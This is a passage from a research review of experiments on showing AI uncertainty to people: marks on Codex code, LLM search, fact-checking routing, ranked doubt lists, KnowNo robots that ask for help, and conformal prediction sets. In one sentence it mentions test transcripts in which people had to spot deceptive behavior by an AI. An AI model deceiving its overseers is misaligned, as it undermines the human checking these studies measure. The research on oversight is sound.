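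In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this distinction on code. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short exercises, each with a faulty solution by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one exercise with no marks, one with marks on improbable code and one with marks on code that a programmer was likely to edit.

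To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each solution beforehand and marked whatever at least four of them had changed. They marked code as improbable where the model's probability was below 0.694, a threshold that made the amount of marking almost the same (205 characters, compared with 203). Any difference in the results therefore comes from where the marks were, not how much code they covered.

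The two methods marked very different things. One solution, meant to convert numbers to base 7, added an unnecessary "0" to every result. The edit marks covered only that "0". The probability marks fell on "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of which were correct. Improbable code tended to appear where a new section began or the model had to choose a name, because many continuations are acceptable there.

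| | No marks | Improbable code | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

With the edit marks, programmers were significantly faster than with the probability marks and added significantly less code than with no marks. They were also faster than with no marks, but that difference fell just short of significance, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since it cut off 70% of attempts in each of the other two conditions but only 44% of those with edit marks.

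The marks also changed what people edited. Programmers left 35% of the likely-edit pieces unchanged when these were marked, compared with 54% of the same pieces when they weren't. Marking improbable code made little difference, with 74% left unchanged when it was marked and 77% when it wasn't. People don't simply edit whatever is highlighted, so a poorly placed mark mostly wastes their attention.

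The edit marks were about as good as marks can be, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training such a system on the records that coding tools keep of users' edits. It would learn what people change, including changes made only for taste, and it would miss the mistakes that people usually overlook, which are the ones a non-expert most needs help with.

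Even accurate marks could show people where a problem was but leave them unsure how to fix it. Programmers rated the edit marks' usefulness at 3.9 out of 7, close to neutral, and one complained of not knowing whether to delete the marked code or add to it. Those with less than a year of Python experience had more trouble using the marks. Across all conditions, they passed 8% of the tests, compared with 52% for those with more than five years.

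There is also nothing to mark when the problem is something missing. The base 7 solution lacked the code to handle one special case, and a programmer who deleted the marked "0" could pass every test without noticing the omission. Some programmers made this mistake, though it was about as common in the other conditions. Similarly, a system that is unsure what a person wants can't mark a fact that the person left out.

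### Marking only the figures

Probability marks did help in an experiment on AI-assisted search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, gave 120 people three tasks. In each, participants used a search tool based on GPT-3 to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain text. For a second, the tool colored a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less and green otherwise. A third saw only the red marks.

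The first two tasks were easy, and all the groups did well. In the third, the tool tended to give one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats down. Only 26% of people with plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those with red and green marks and 53% of those with red marks alone. The groups' ratings of the tool's reliability didn't differ significantly, so the warnings didn't noticeably discourage people from using it.

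People chose better with the marks because they asked the tool again. Among people who began by asking it for the whole comparison, 2 of 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the tool's answer was right, and 2 of 19 did in the third, where it was wrong. With marks, 5 of 24 did in the second task and 15 of 31 in the third. The marks therefore increased checking mainly when the answer was wrong, which the displays in the medical experiment largely failed to do.

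This experiment and the coding one both used the model's probabilities, but their results may have differed because Spatharioti and colleagues marked only measurements. A vehicle has one correct cargo space under a given definition, so when a model gives two figures similar probabilities, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two possible names for a variable may both be fine. Restricting the marks to names, dates, doses and other facts with a single right value would remove much of the noise from word probabilities, although a model can still give a wrong figure a high probability.

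The researchers also arranged the task to suit the marks. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so its errors there usually had low probabilities, and a quick second query was likely to return the right figures. With an ordinary chatbot, a second query may well repeat the mistake. The experiment shows that people respond to a well-placed mark, but it gives little evidence of how often real marks would be well placed.

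These experiments suggest that a mark helps when it predicts where a person would need to act and the person can do so. The shaded words in the medical experiment didn't meet the first condition, because they marked uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. The edit marks and the colored measurements met both conditions, at least for people who could fix code or ask again.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) shows that accurate marks can still make little difference. In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no marks, and the others saw marks based on the translation model's uncertainty, on a program trained to detect errors, or on the words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. That last method is nearly the same as the one behind the edit marks for code. No method consistently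 made the translators faster, and the effects of marks based on earlier translators' changes differed only modestly from those of the automatic marks.

Professional translators compare every sentence with the original anyway, so a mark saves them less reading than it would save someone deciding which parts of an answer to look up. Results also differed by subject. Two thirds of the translators who saw marks worked more slowly with them on biomedical texts than they later did without them, some taking twice as long, but two thirds worked faster with marks on social media posts. With only six translators per display, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

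### From marks to a list of things to check

Someone reading a long answer may face dozens of marks and have time to follow up only a few. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that ranks the doubtful passages and explains each one. They first watched 12 people read AI-written text and talk through their doubts. These readers questioned single words, whole sentences, longer passages and the relations between statements, such as two dates that couldn't both be right. The readers wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and to learn why each was doubtful.

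U-Lens picks out candidates of all these kinds. For words, sentences and passages, it estimates the chance that the facts support the text, and ranks each item by

priority = 1 − P(supported).

The estimate comes from a statistical model that uses the language model's word probabilities, similar signals and the type of item. The researchers fitted it to 7,059 items that an AI judge with web search had labeled as supported or not. This step, which the raw shading in the medical experiment lacked, turns uncertainty about words into a prediction of factual error. U-Lens ranks conflicts between statements by another model's confidence that each conflict exists.

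Selecting an item opens a card that lists the possible error, the evidence that would settle the question and next steps, such as searching the web or asking another model. The card gives the reader a specific claim to test, for example that the text mixes up two locations.

Eighteen people tried U-Lens and a simpler display that used the same statistical model to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five items in it.

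| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on correct items (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judged items correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of handoff note (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgments. With U-Lens, nearly every item that people checked contained an error, yet they still misjudged more than a quarter of them. U-Lens helped people find doubtful claims much more than it helped them judge those claims correctly. People took the recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, and some used the card mainly to work out what to ask.

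U-Lens marked smaller pieces of text than the labels did, ranked them, explained them and suggested actions, and any of these differences could account for the time saved. The ranking is a strong candidate, since 16 of the 18 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. Eight found the explanations too long or repetitive, so a ranked list with one line about each doubt might keep most of the benefit.

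As with the shaded words, people may assume unmarked text is safe. Several programmers in the coding study said they had read unmarked code as correct, and one U-Lens participant said of an unmarked sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Mei and colleagues counted the checks people wasted, but not the errors they left in the parts U-Lens hadn't marked. A person with five checks could use one on an unmarked sentence chosen at random. One check would prove little, but the results over many texts would show whether the list was missing errors.

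## Fact-checkers shown evidence, verdicts or confidence

A ranked list like the one in U-Lens directs a reader to the most doubtful parts of a single text. Confidence scores can similarly be used to select which of thousands of texts a person checks. But these are the texts on which the AI is least reliable, so its opinion may be of little use to the person checking them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied both which items to send to people and what to show them.

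### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out runs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. With only two possible verdicts, the score could not fall below 0.5.

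If the score was above 0.62, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise the verdict came from a majority vote of crowdworkers, who researched the sentence online without AI help. That is a fine line to draw. With 33 runs, a split of 21 to 12 scores 0.64 and stays with the AI, while 20 to 13 scores 0.61 and goes to people. (The 475 crowdworkers actually rated all 1,918 sentences, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what any cutoff would have achieved.)

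Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority vote 80.6%. But 280 sentences scored 0.62 or less, and on these the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Handing those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points,

from 87.7% to 89.3%. People who were worse than the AI in general still improved its results, because they took over only the one sentence in seven where they were better.

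The same figures show that this kind of routing can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences. No person would have seen the other 125, so even perfect fact-checkers could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues also picked the cutoff that worked best on these sentences and reported its accuracy on the same sentences, which slightly overstates how well the method works. But a range of cutoffs below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular cutoff.

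### Evidence without a verdict

Next, the researchers divided raters from the same pool into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work: its search results, selected evidence (word-for-word quotations with links), reasoning, verdict, and confidence, given as a band and a percentage such as "low (65%)". The researchers explained that the percentage was roughly the chance that the AI's verdict was right, which rules out most of the misreadings from the chatbot interviews. They also warned raters in several places that the AI could be wrong.

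The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, not majority votes, on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

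Evidence was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight points when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. With the reasoning and verdict added, accuracy rose by about 15 points when the AI was right and fell by about as much when it was wrong.

Showing people only a verdict and a confidence score also produced overreliance. On sentences the AI had got wrong, it cut the odds of a correct rating by about 30% compared with no help. The overreliance seems to come from the verdict rather than the score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on these sentences, though not significantly. When people saw everything else, adding the score, if anything, slightly reduced overreliance. The odds of a correct rating fell by 47% with the score and by 54% without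 it.

Evidence can help people even when the AI that gathered it reached the wrong verdict, because the AI may have found a decisive quotation and misread it. Someone who reads the quotation without the verdict can then still get the answer right. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the evidence itself was sound. The AI's selection of quotations was probably a large part of the benefit, since raw search results took people the longest to work through and helped no one. However, the selection could have been one-sided, because the quotations came from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict. Any such bias did not visibly mislead people on these sentences.

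One group saw a complete case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than people working alone (64.9%). They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

Crowdworkers have little to lose from a wrong answer, which might explain why so many went along with the AI. The researchers tested this by offering to double the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not reduce overreliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Their odds of rating those sentences correctly were a third of the odds for unaided raters offered the same bonus.

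### The effect of practice

A larger group of raters then used the evidence display, with several people rating each sentence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which by the earlier arithmetic adds 3.5 points to the AI's 87.7%. The total in the paper, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 91.3%, which looks like a gain of two points over the 89.3% from routing without assistance.

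Practice probably accounts for some of the apparent two-point gain from evidence. The 89.3% came from the first wave of raters, while the 91.3% came from a later wave open to everyone who had taken part before. A third wave tested people from the same pool after they had done more fact-checking. Without any help, individual raters in this wave were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 67.3% in the second wave, and routing to their majority vote gave 90.3% overall. Experienced raters therefore achieved roughly half of the gain without evidence.

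For these raters, evidence made no significant difference, and routing with evidence reached 90.5% overall. The full display with confidence lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. It also lowered the overall result by 1.4 points to 88.9%, a loss nearly as large as the original gain from routing.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help changes as people improve. This fits what they observed, but people could choose whether to come back, so the waves differed in more than practice. Many overseers will also never get this much practice. The tenant who asks one question about a notice period is closer to the second wave of raters, and evidence did help them.

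### Did the confidence score get a fair test?

All 280 doubtful sentences had scores between 50% and 62%, and the raters in the ten-group experiment saw no score above 75%. Scores that hardly vary don't help a person decide which sentences need more care. If the scores were calibrated, the AI's chance of being right differed by at most 12 percentage points across the 280 sentences, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would have gained little beyond what routing had already achieved with them.

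The third wave removed this restriction by showing raters all 1,918 sentences. Most had high scores, so a low score should have stood out as a warning. On the doubtful sentences, raters still did four points worse with the full display than without it, so the narrow range can't be the whole explanation. Across the full set, however, people with AI assistance did better than people without it, because the AI was usually right, though they did worse than the AI alone.

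A person who judges every answer a system gives, as most chatbot users do, may therefore benefit from seeing a verdict and a confidence score. The case for leaving these out is strongest when routing has already removed the easy items.

People do respond to scores that vary. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open on the same screen. For each claim, people could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when the certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. This didn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen claims so that high certainty was equally common with both. Even so, people used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones. The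 documents are the most likely reason, since people said they used them in 68% of their decisions and the certainty in 31%.

A third of the participants also read an explanation of why the AI was unsure. The researchers generated these explanations with a method from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025). The method finds passages where the claim and the documents agree or conflict, and has the model explain how they affect its certainty. People in that earlier study judged such explanations more helpful than those from ordinary prompting.

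The explanations did not clearly change how much people relied on the AI's verdicts. People used 32% of the wrong verdicts when they read why the AI was unsure, 36% when they read no explanation and 39% when they read a justification of the verdict, but these differences could be due to chance. Some people, understandably, found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. For a claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it, one explanation noted that "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. That match doesn't help a reader decide whether the claim is true.

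Both kinds of explanation also seem to have replaced some reading. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of doubtful steps similarly reduced link clicks.

### Routing on other kinds of questions

Routing may be unusually well suited to sentences with two possible verdicts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a mix of questions, including factual lookups, comprehension of long stories and graduate-level science. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers set the cutoffs on one group of questions and tested them on another, which avoids the weakness in the Google study.

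On the 952 test questions, the AI answered 68.9% correctly, the majority vote of three people 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%. The rule's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone amounts to four questions, three factual lookups and one in science, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always picked the better answer would have reached about 78%.

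A newer and larger test was no more successful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings with answers from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on 3,957 items, including two sets of factual questions. Perfect routing between people and Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

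The models' stated confidence was not worthless in that study, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But a router needs to find the AI's mistakes that people would avoid, which is harder than finding its mistakes. Sending an item to a person pays off only if, at that confidence score,

P(person is right) > P(AI is right).

On the doubtful sentences in the Google study, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's, to 71.3% compared with 60.5%. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 35.2% of the time. As in the census experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the items that were hard for the AI were mostly hard for people too. The kind of question also matters. An AI that is unsure between two verdicts is right only about half the time, which a moderately careful person can beat, whereas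 most people have no good answer to an open question in graduate-level science.

### Showing more than one answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In one version, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Showing a second answer conveys doubt without a number, and that answer may be right when the first is wrong.

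Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Those averages include some transcripts in which people had to spot deceptive behavior by an AI. On the other questions, individual accuracy rose from about 25% to 33%, and the AI's was 30%.

Over the whole set, people improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first candidate, even when the second was right.

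The suggestions worked best where they were easy to check. On questions about long stories, individual accuracy rose from 35% to 54%. A reader who missed the relevant passage among thousands of words can use a suggested answer to go back and find it. When a suggestion is as hard to verify as the original question is to answer, the reader can instead accept it without checking.

To discourage people from deferring to the AI's top candidate, Shi and colleagues showed three candidates in random order, without confidence scores. People were still worse at correcting the AI when they saw the candidates. On items that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, the majority vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. On items Sonnet got right, the majority vote's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the candidates.

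The drop in accuracy was especially large, at 26.3 points, on one set of factual questions. The model that wrote the candidate answers could not search the web, so many of them were probably poor, and a list of plausible answers may have discouraged people from searching for themselves. These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the drop. Still, showing the candidates in random order and hiding their scores did not prevent overreliance.

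### Asking people about one step

A system can also ask a person to supply the part it is unsure of. In the second kind of help that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. For example, the question of who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born can be split into when she was born and who won that year's election. The person had to answer any smaller question that scored below 0.8, and could leave the AI's other answers alone or comment on them. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

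The table shows how many of the test questions with the lowest confidence each method got right. The figures for people, with or without help, are majority results.

| Type of question | People alone | AI alone | People with two candidates | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup (20) | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (16) | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
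| Specialist exam questions (11) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Asking the person has a chance of working on factual lookups, though the numbers are tiny. The AI passed about half of the smaller questions to people, who could search for each fact separately. The combined answers were better than those from either people or the AI alone.

On the stories, the result looks like a large improvement over unaided people, but the AI sent only 0.5% of the smaller questions to them. The final answers were essentially its own, and they matched its score exactly. On the science questions, the AI was sometimes at least 90% confident of every step, asked the person nothing and still got the answer wrong. Crowdworkers also lacked the expertise for many of the steps it did pass on. (The right answer to every science question happened to be the first option, which may have affected the other columns.)

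Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty with a version that used Gemini. This version measured its confidence by how often repeated answers to a smaller question agreed, and filled in the answers it was confident of. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones. Across all the tasks, people using it were 21.8% accurate on items that Gemini got wrong when answering alone, compared with 36.2% for unaided people.

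These smaller questions were about facts about the world, which the person often had to look up and could get wrong. When a system is instead unsure what someone wants, the person it asks usually knows the answer already.

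## Robots that turn a confidence score into a question

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may not know which bowl to use if there are two on the counter and one is metal. Its owner can answer in a word, so the robot only has to recognize that it should ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses a language model's confidence scores to decide when a robot asks and which choices it offers. Robotics researchers were still building on it in 2026.

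### From scores to a question

KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next actions, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, labels them A to E and asks the model which is correct. The probabilities the model gives to the letters are the confidence scores.

Scoring each option's letter instead of its full sentence avoids a length bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on how long it is. In a simulated test with instructions containing vague phrases such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help on 79% of tasks when KnowNo scored letters and on all of them when it scored sentences.

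The robot then needs a cutoff. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cutoff using past tasks for which someone has marked the right action. Suppose there are nine such tasks, and the model gave the right action these scores, from lowest to highest:

0.12, 0.25, 0.38, 0.51, 0.60, 0.72, 0.81, 0.90, 0.96

With N past tasks and an acceptable failure rate of ε, the cutoff is the kth lowest score, where

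k = (N + 1) × ε, rounded down.

If the owner accepts a 20% failure rate, k is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the cutoff is 0.25 and every action that scores at least that much stays. Say the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl scores 0.35, and the other three options share the remaining 0.10. Two actions stay, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.83 and nothing else had reached 0.25, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

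This works if the new task comes from the same mix of tasks as the old ones. The score of its right action is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. That score falls below the cutoff only if it is one of the two lowest, so the right action stays 80% of the time.

The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. A model that often gives the right action a low score produces a low cutoff, so more wrong actions pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which favored options D and E regardless of their content. It still reached the right plan on 87% of kitchen tasks, against a target of 85%, but it needed help on 86% of them. Google's PaLM 2 needed help on 67%.

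The person never has to see a score. When the robot was sorting food by its owner's tastes and couldn't decide between the plates for liked and disliked foods, KnowNo could turn the two remaining actions into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" A system can therefore use scores to decide when to ask a question and what choices to offer. In the tenant's case, a first contract at 70% and a renewal at 30% would both pass a cutoff of 25%, so the system would ask which one it was.

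### What the guarantee covers

The target holds on average for tasks like those used to set the cutoff. A robot could meet an 85% target overall while exceeding it with drinks and missing it with bowls, and a cutoff set in one kitchen may not suit another. A cutoff set from just nine tasks could also be bad by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and tightened the cutoff so that there was a 99% chance of drawing a set of tasks whose cutoff would meet the target. Labeling 400 tasks took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

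The 85% target also counts the tasks on which the person helped, so an owner who hears no question shouldn't conclude that the robot is 85% likely to be right. On the kitchen tasks with PaLM 2, the robot reached the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help 67% of the time. If all the failures had fallen among the 33% of tasks on which it didn't ask, it would have been wrong on 13 / 33, or 39%, of those. That is the worst case, because the robot can also fail after asking, when none of its choices is right and the person has to stop it.

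Conformal prediction also doesn't make the scores more informative. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 often moved its probability to one wrong look-alike piece. If many of the past tasks were like that, the cutoff would have to be very low, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

### How often the robots asked

The table shows the results on two real robots, one working in an office kitchen and the other sorting toy food in several steps.

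| | Kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 75% |
| Right plan | 87% | 76% |
| Task completed | 76% | 74% |
| Asked for help | 67% of tasks | 92% of tasks (58% of steps) |
| Right plan if never allowed to ask | 62% | 41% |

In the kitchen, the robot failed to complete some tasks that it had planned correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover these failures, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. For the sorting tasks, the researchers set the cutoff using the lowest score in each sequence of steps, so that the target applied to the whole task.

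Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of score, highest first, until their scores reach a chosen total. When they tuned this rule to match KnowNo's planning success, the robot asked on 81% of the kitchen tasks and 72% of the sorting steps, about 14 percentage points more than with KnowNo in each case. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, describes two other approaches, neither of which lets the owner choose a success rate: giving the model examples of when to ask, or asking whenever its top two scores are close.

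The robots asked so often because the researchers had made many of the instructions ambiguous. In simulation, with a target of 85%, the robot asked on 18% of tasks when the wording was merely unusual, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked on 69% when the instruction left out a direction, as in "next to the green bowl".

These results show that KnowNo asks at useful moments, but they don't show that people can answer its questions. The researchers assumed accurate answers throughout, and the food preferences belonged to a simulated person.

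### What newer robots do differently

Asking what the owner wants doesn't help a robot that lacks the skill to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore gives the robot a third choice besides acting and asking, which is to learn. The system generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model then evaluates which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and conformal prediction determines which options to keep.

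If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks something like "Did you want it on the left or right?" If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, and it later trains on the correction. Taking over is far more work for a person than answering a question, so the robot shouldn't request it when an answer would be enough. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement on ambiguous tasks over earlier systems that choose among movements without calibration.

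Other researchers have tried to make the questions rarer or easier. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that conformal prediction leaves a single action more often, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) looks for questions that narrow the possibilities quickly and are easy to answer. If a robot is looking for one of eight cups and four are red, asking whether the cup is red always rules out four, while asking about one particular cup usually rules out only that one.

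### When a question is worth its cost

A single success target counts all failures equally, although putting a metal bowl in the microwave is worse than putting a drink in the wrong drawer. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) had already described a rule that accounts for this difference. A system should ask when asking has a higher expected utility than acting.

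Suppose a wrong action costs the person 30 minutes, a question costs 2 minutes, and a right action costs nothing. If the system's chance of being right is p, the expected cost of acting is

(1 − p) × 30 minutes.

At 85% confidence, acting loses an expected 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 minutes, more than the 2 minutes a question takes, so the system should ask. The two times are equal when (1 − p) × 30 = 2, which gives p ≈ 93.3%. Above that confidence, the system should act.

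This assumes that the person answers correctly. If an inattentive person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the system follows it, asking costs

2 + 0.10 × 30 = 5 minutes.

That is more than 4.5 minutes, so acting is now better than asking at 85% confidence. The break-even point falls to 83.3%. At 70% confidence, acting would lose 9 minutes on average, so even this person would be worth asking.

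Horvitz stated the rule in terms of expected utility, which can include annoyance and distraction as well as time. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook that read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask or open the calendar. With three choices there are usually two thresholds. Say that:

- doing nothing costs a user who wants an appointment 60 seconds of manual work;
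- opening the calendar costs a user who doesn't want one 40 seconds;
- a question always costs 10 seconds.

If p is the chance that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing loses the user 60p seconds on average and opening the calendar loses 40(1 − p). Asking loses the least time when p is between 17% and 75%. If the user is concentrating and a question loses them 25 seconds instead, asking is never the best choice. In practice, an unwanted calendar would also bother this user more, so asking would still be best for some values of p. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly, so they didn't have to put a value on every outcome.

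The cost rule and KnowNo can disagree. In the earlier example, a robot using KnowNo would act on a score of 0.83 because no other action passed the cutoff. If a mistake wastes 30 minutes and a question takes 2, a robot using the cost rule would ask, because acting would waste 5.1 minutes on average.

The cost rule needs a calibrated score. If a system reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, it will act on an expected loss of 1.5 minutes when the average loss is 6. KnowNo works even with poorly calibrated scores, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. A designer could combine the two by setting a stricter target for actions that are hard to undo and finding the cutoff from past tasks that involved such actions.

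### Do people choose better from a set of options?

Conformal prediction can also produce a list of possible answers for a person to judge. The list gets longer as the model gets less confident. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a randomized study of 450 people. Participants identified an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of name in a sentence. They had no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did.

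People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than either of the other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people with three options. The conformal lists were shorter on average and helped most when they contained only one answer.

The study had no group that always saw a single answer, so it can't show whether a list is better. It may not be, because the model's top answer on the emotion task was right 67% of the time, and people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with the lists. The same was true of the names.

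Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They had 600 people label photos, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no AI answers, the AI's top answer, its top ten or a conformal list. The researchers distorted three quarters of the photos with effects such as blur or snow. The table gives the share of photos people labeled correctly.

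| Photos | AI's top answer correct | No AI | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 100% | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, undistorted (lists of about 8) | 40% | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, distorted (lists of about 30) | 0% | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, distorted (lists of about 91) | 10% | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

When the top answer was right, the alternatives mainly gave people a chance to choose a wrong label. The conformal lists for the easy photos always included the right label, but people still chose another one a fifth of the time. When the top answer was usually wrong, a list was much better than a single answer, which could be worse than none. But lists of about 91 labels left people no more accurate than those working without AI.

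Over all the photos, people were right 66% of the time with conformal lists and 63% with one answer. That small advantage depends on how many hard photos the researchers included. With an AI that is usually right, people could easily do better with the single answer. The displays with one and ten answers also showed the AI's probabilities, while the conformal lists did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

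It isn't obvious how a person should use a list without probabilities. A list containing "one month" and "two months" looks the same whether the model is split evenly between them or strongly favors one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes a similar point and notes that nobody has a clear account of how these lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

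A later experiment got better results by limiting people's choices. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI scored the burning squares, and players could choose only those whose scores were close to the best. With the most effective setting, they did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone, measured by how much of the forest caught fire.

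No group in the game saw a single recommendation that they were free to ignore, so this experiment doesn't settle the question either. The restriction is also awkward for an overseer because it improves results by blocking choices that the AI scores badly, including the occasional choice that would have been right. KnowNo at least lets the person stop the robot when the right action is missing.

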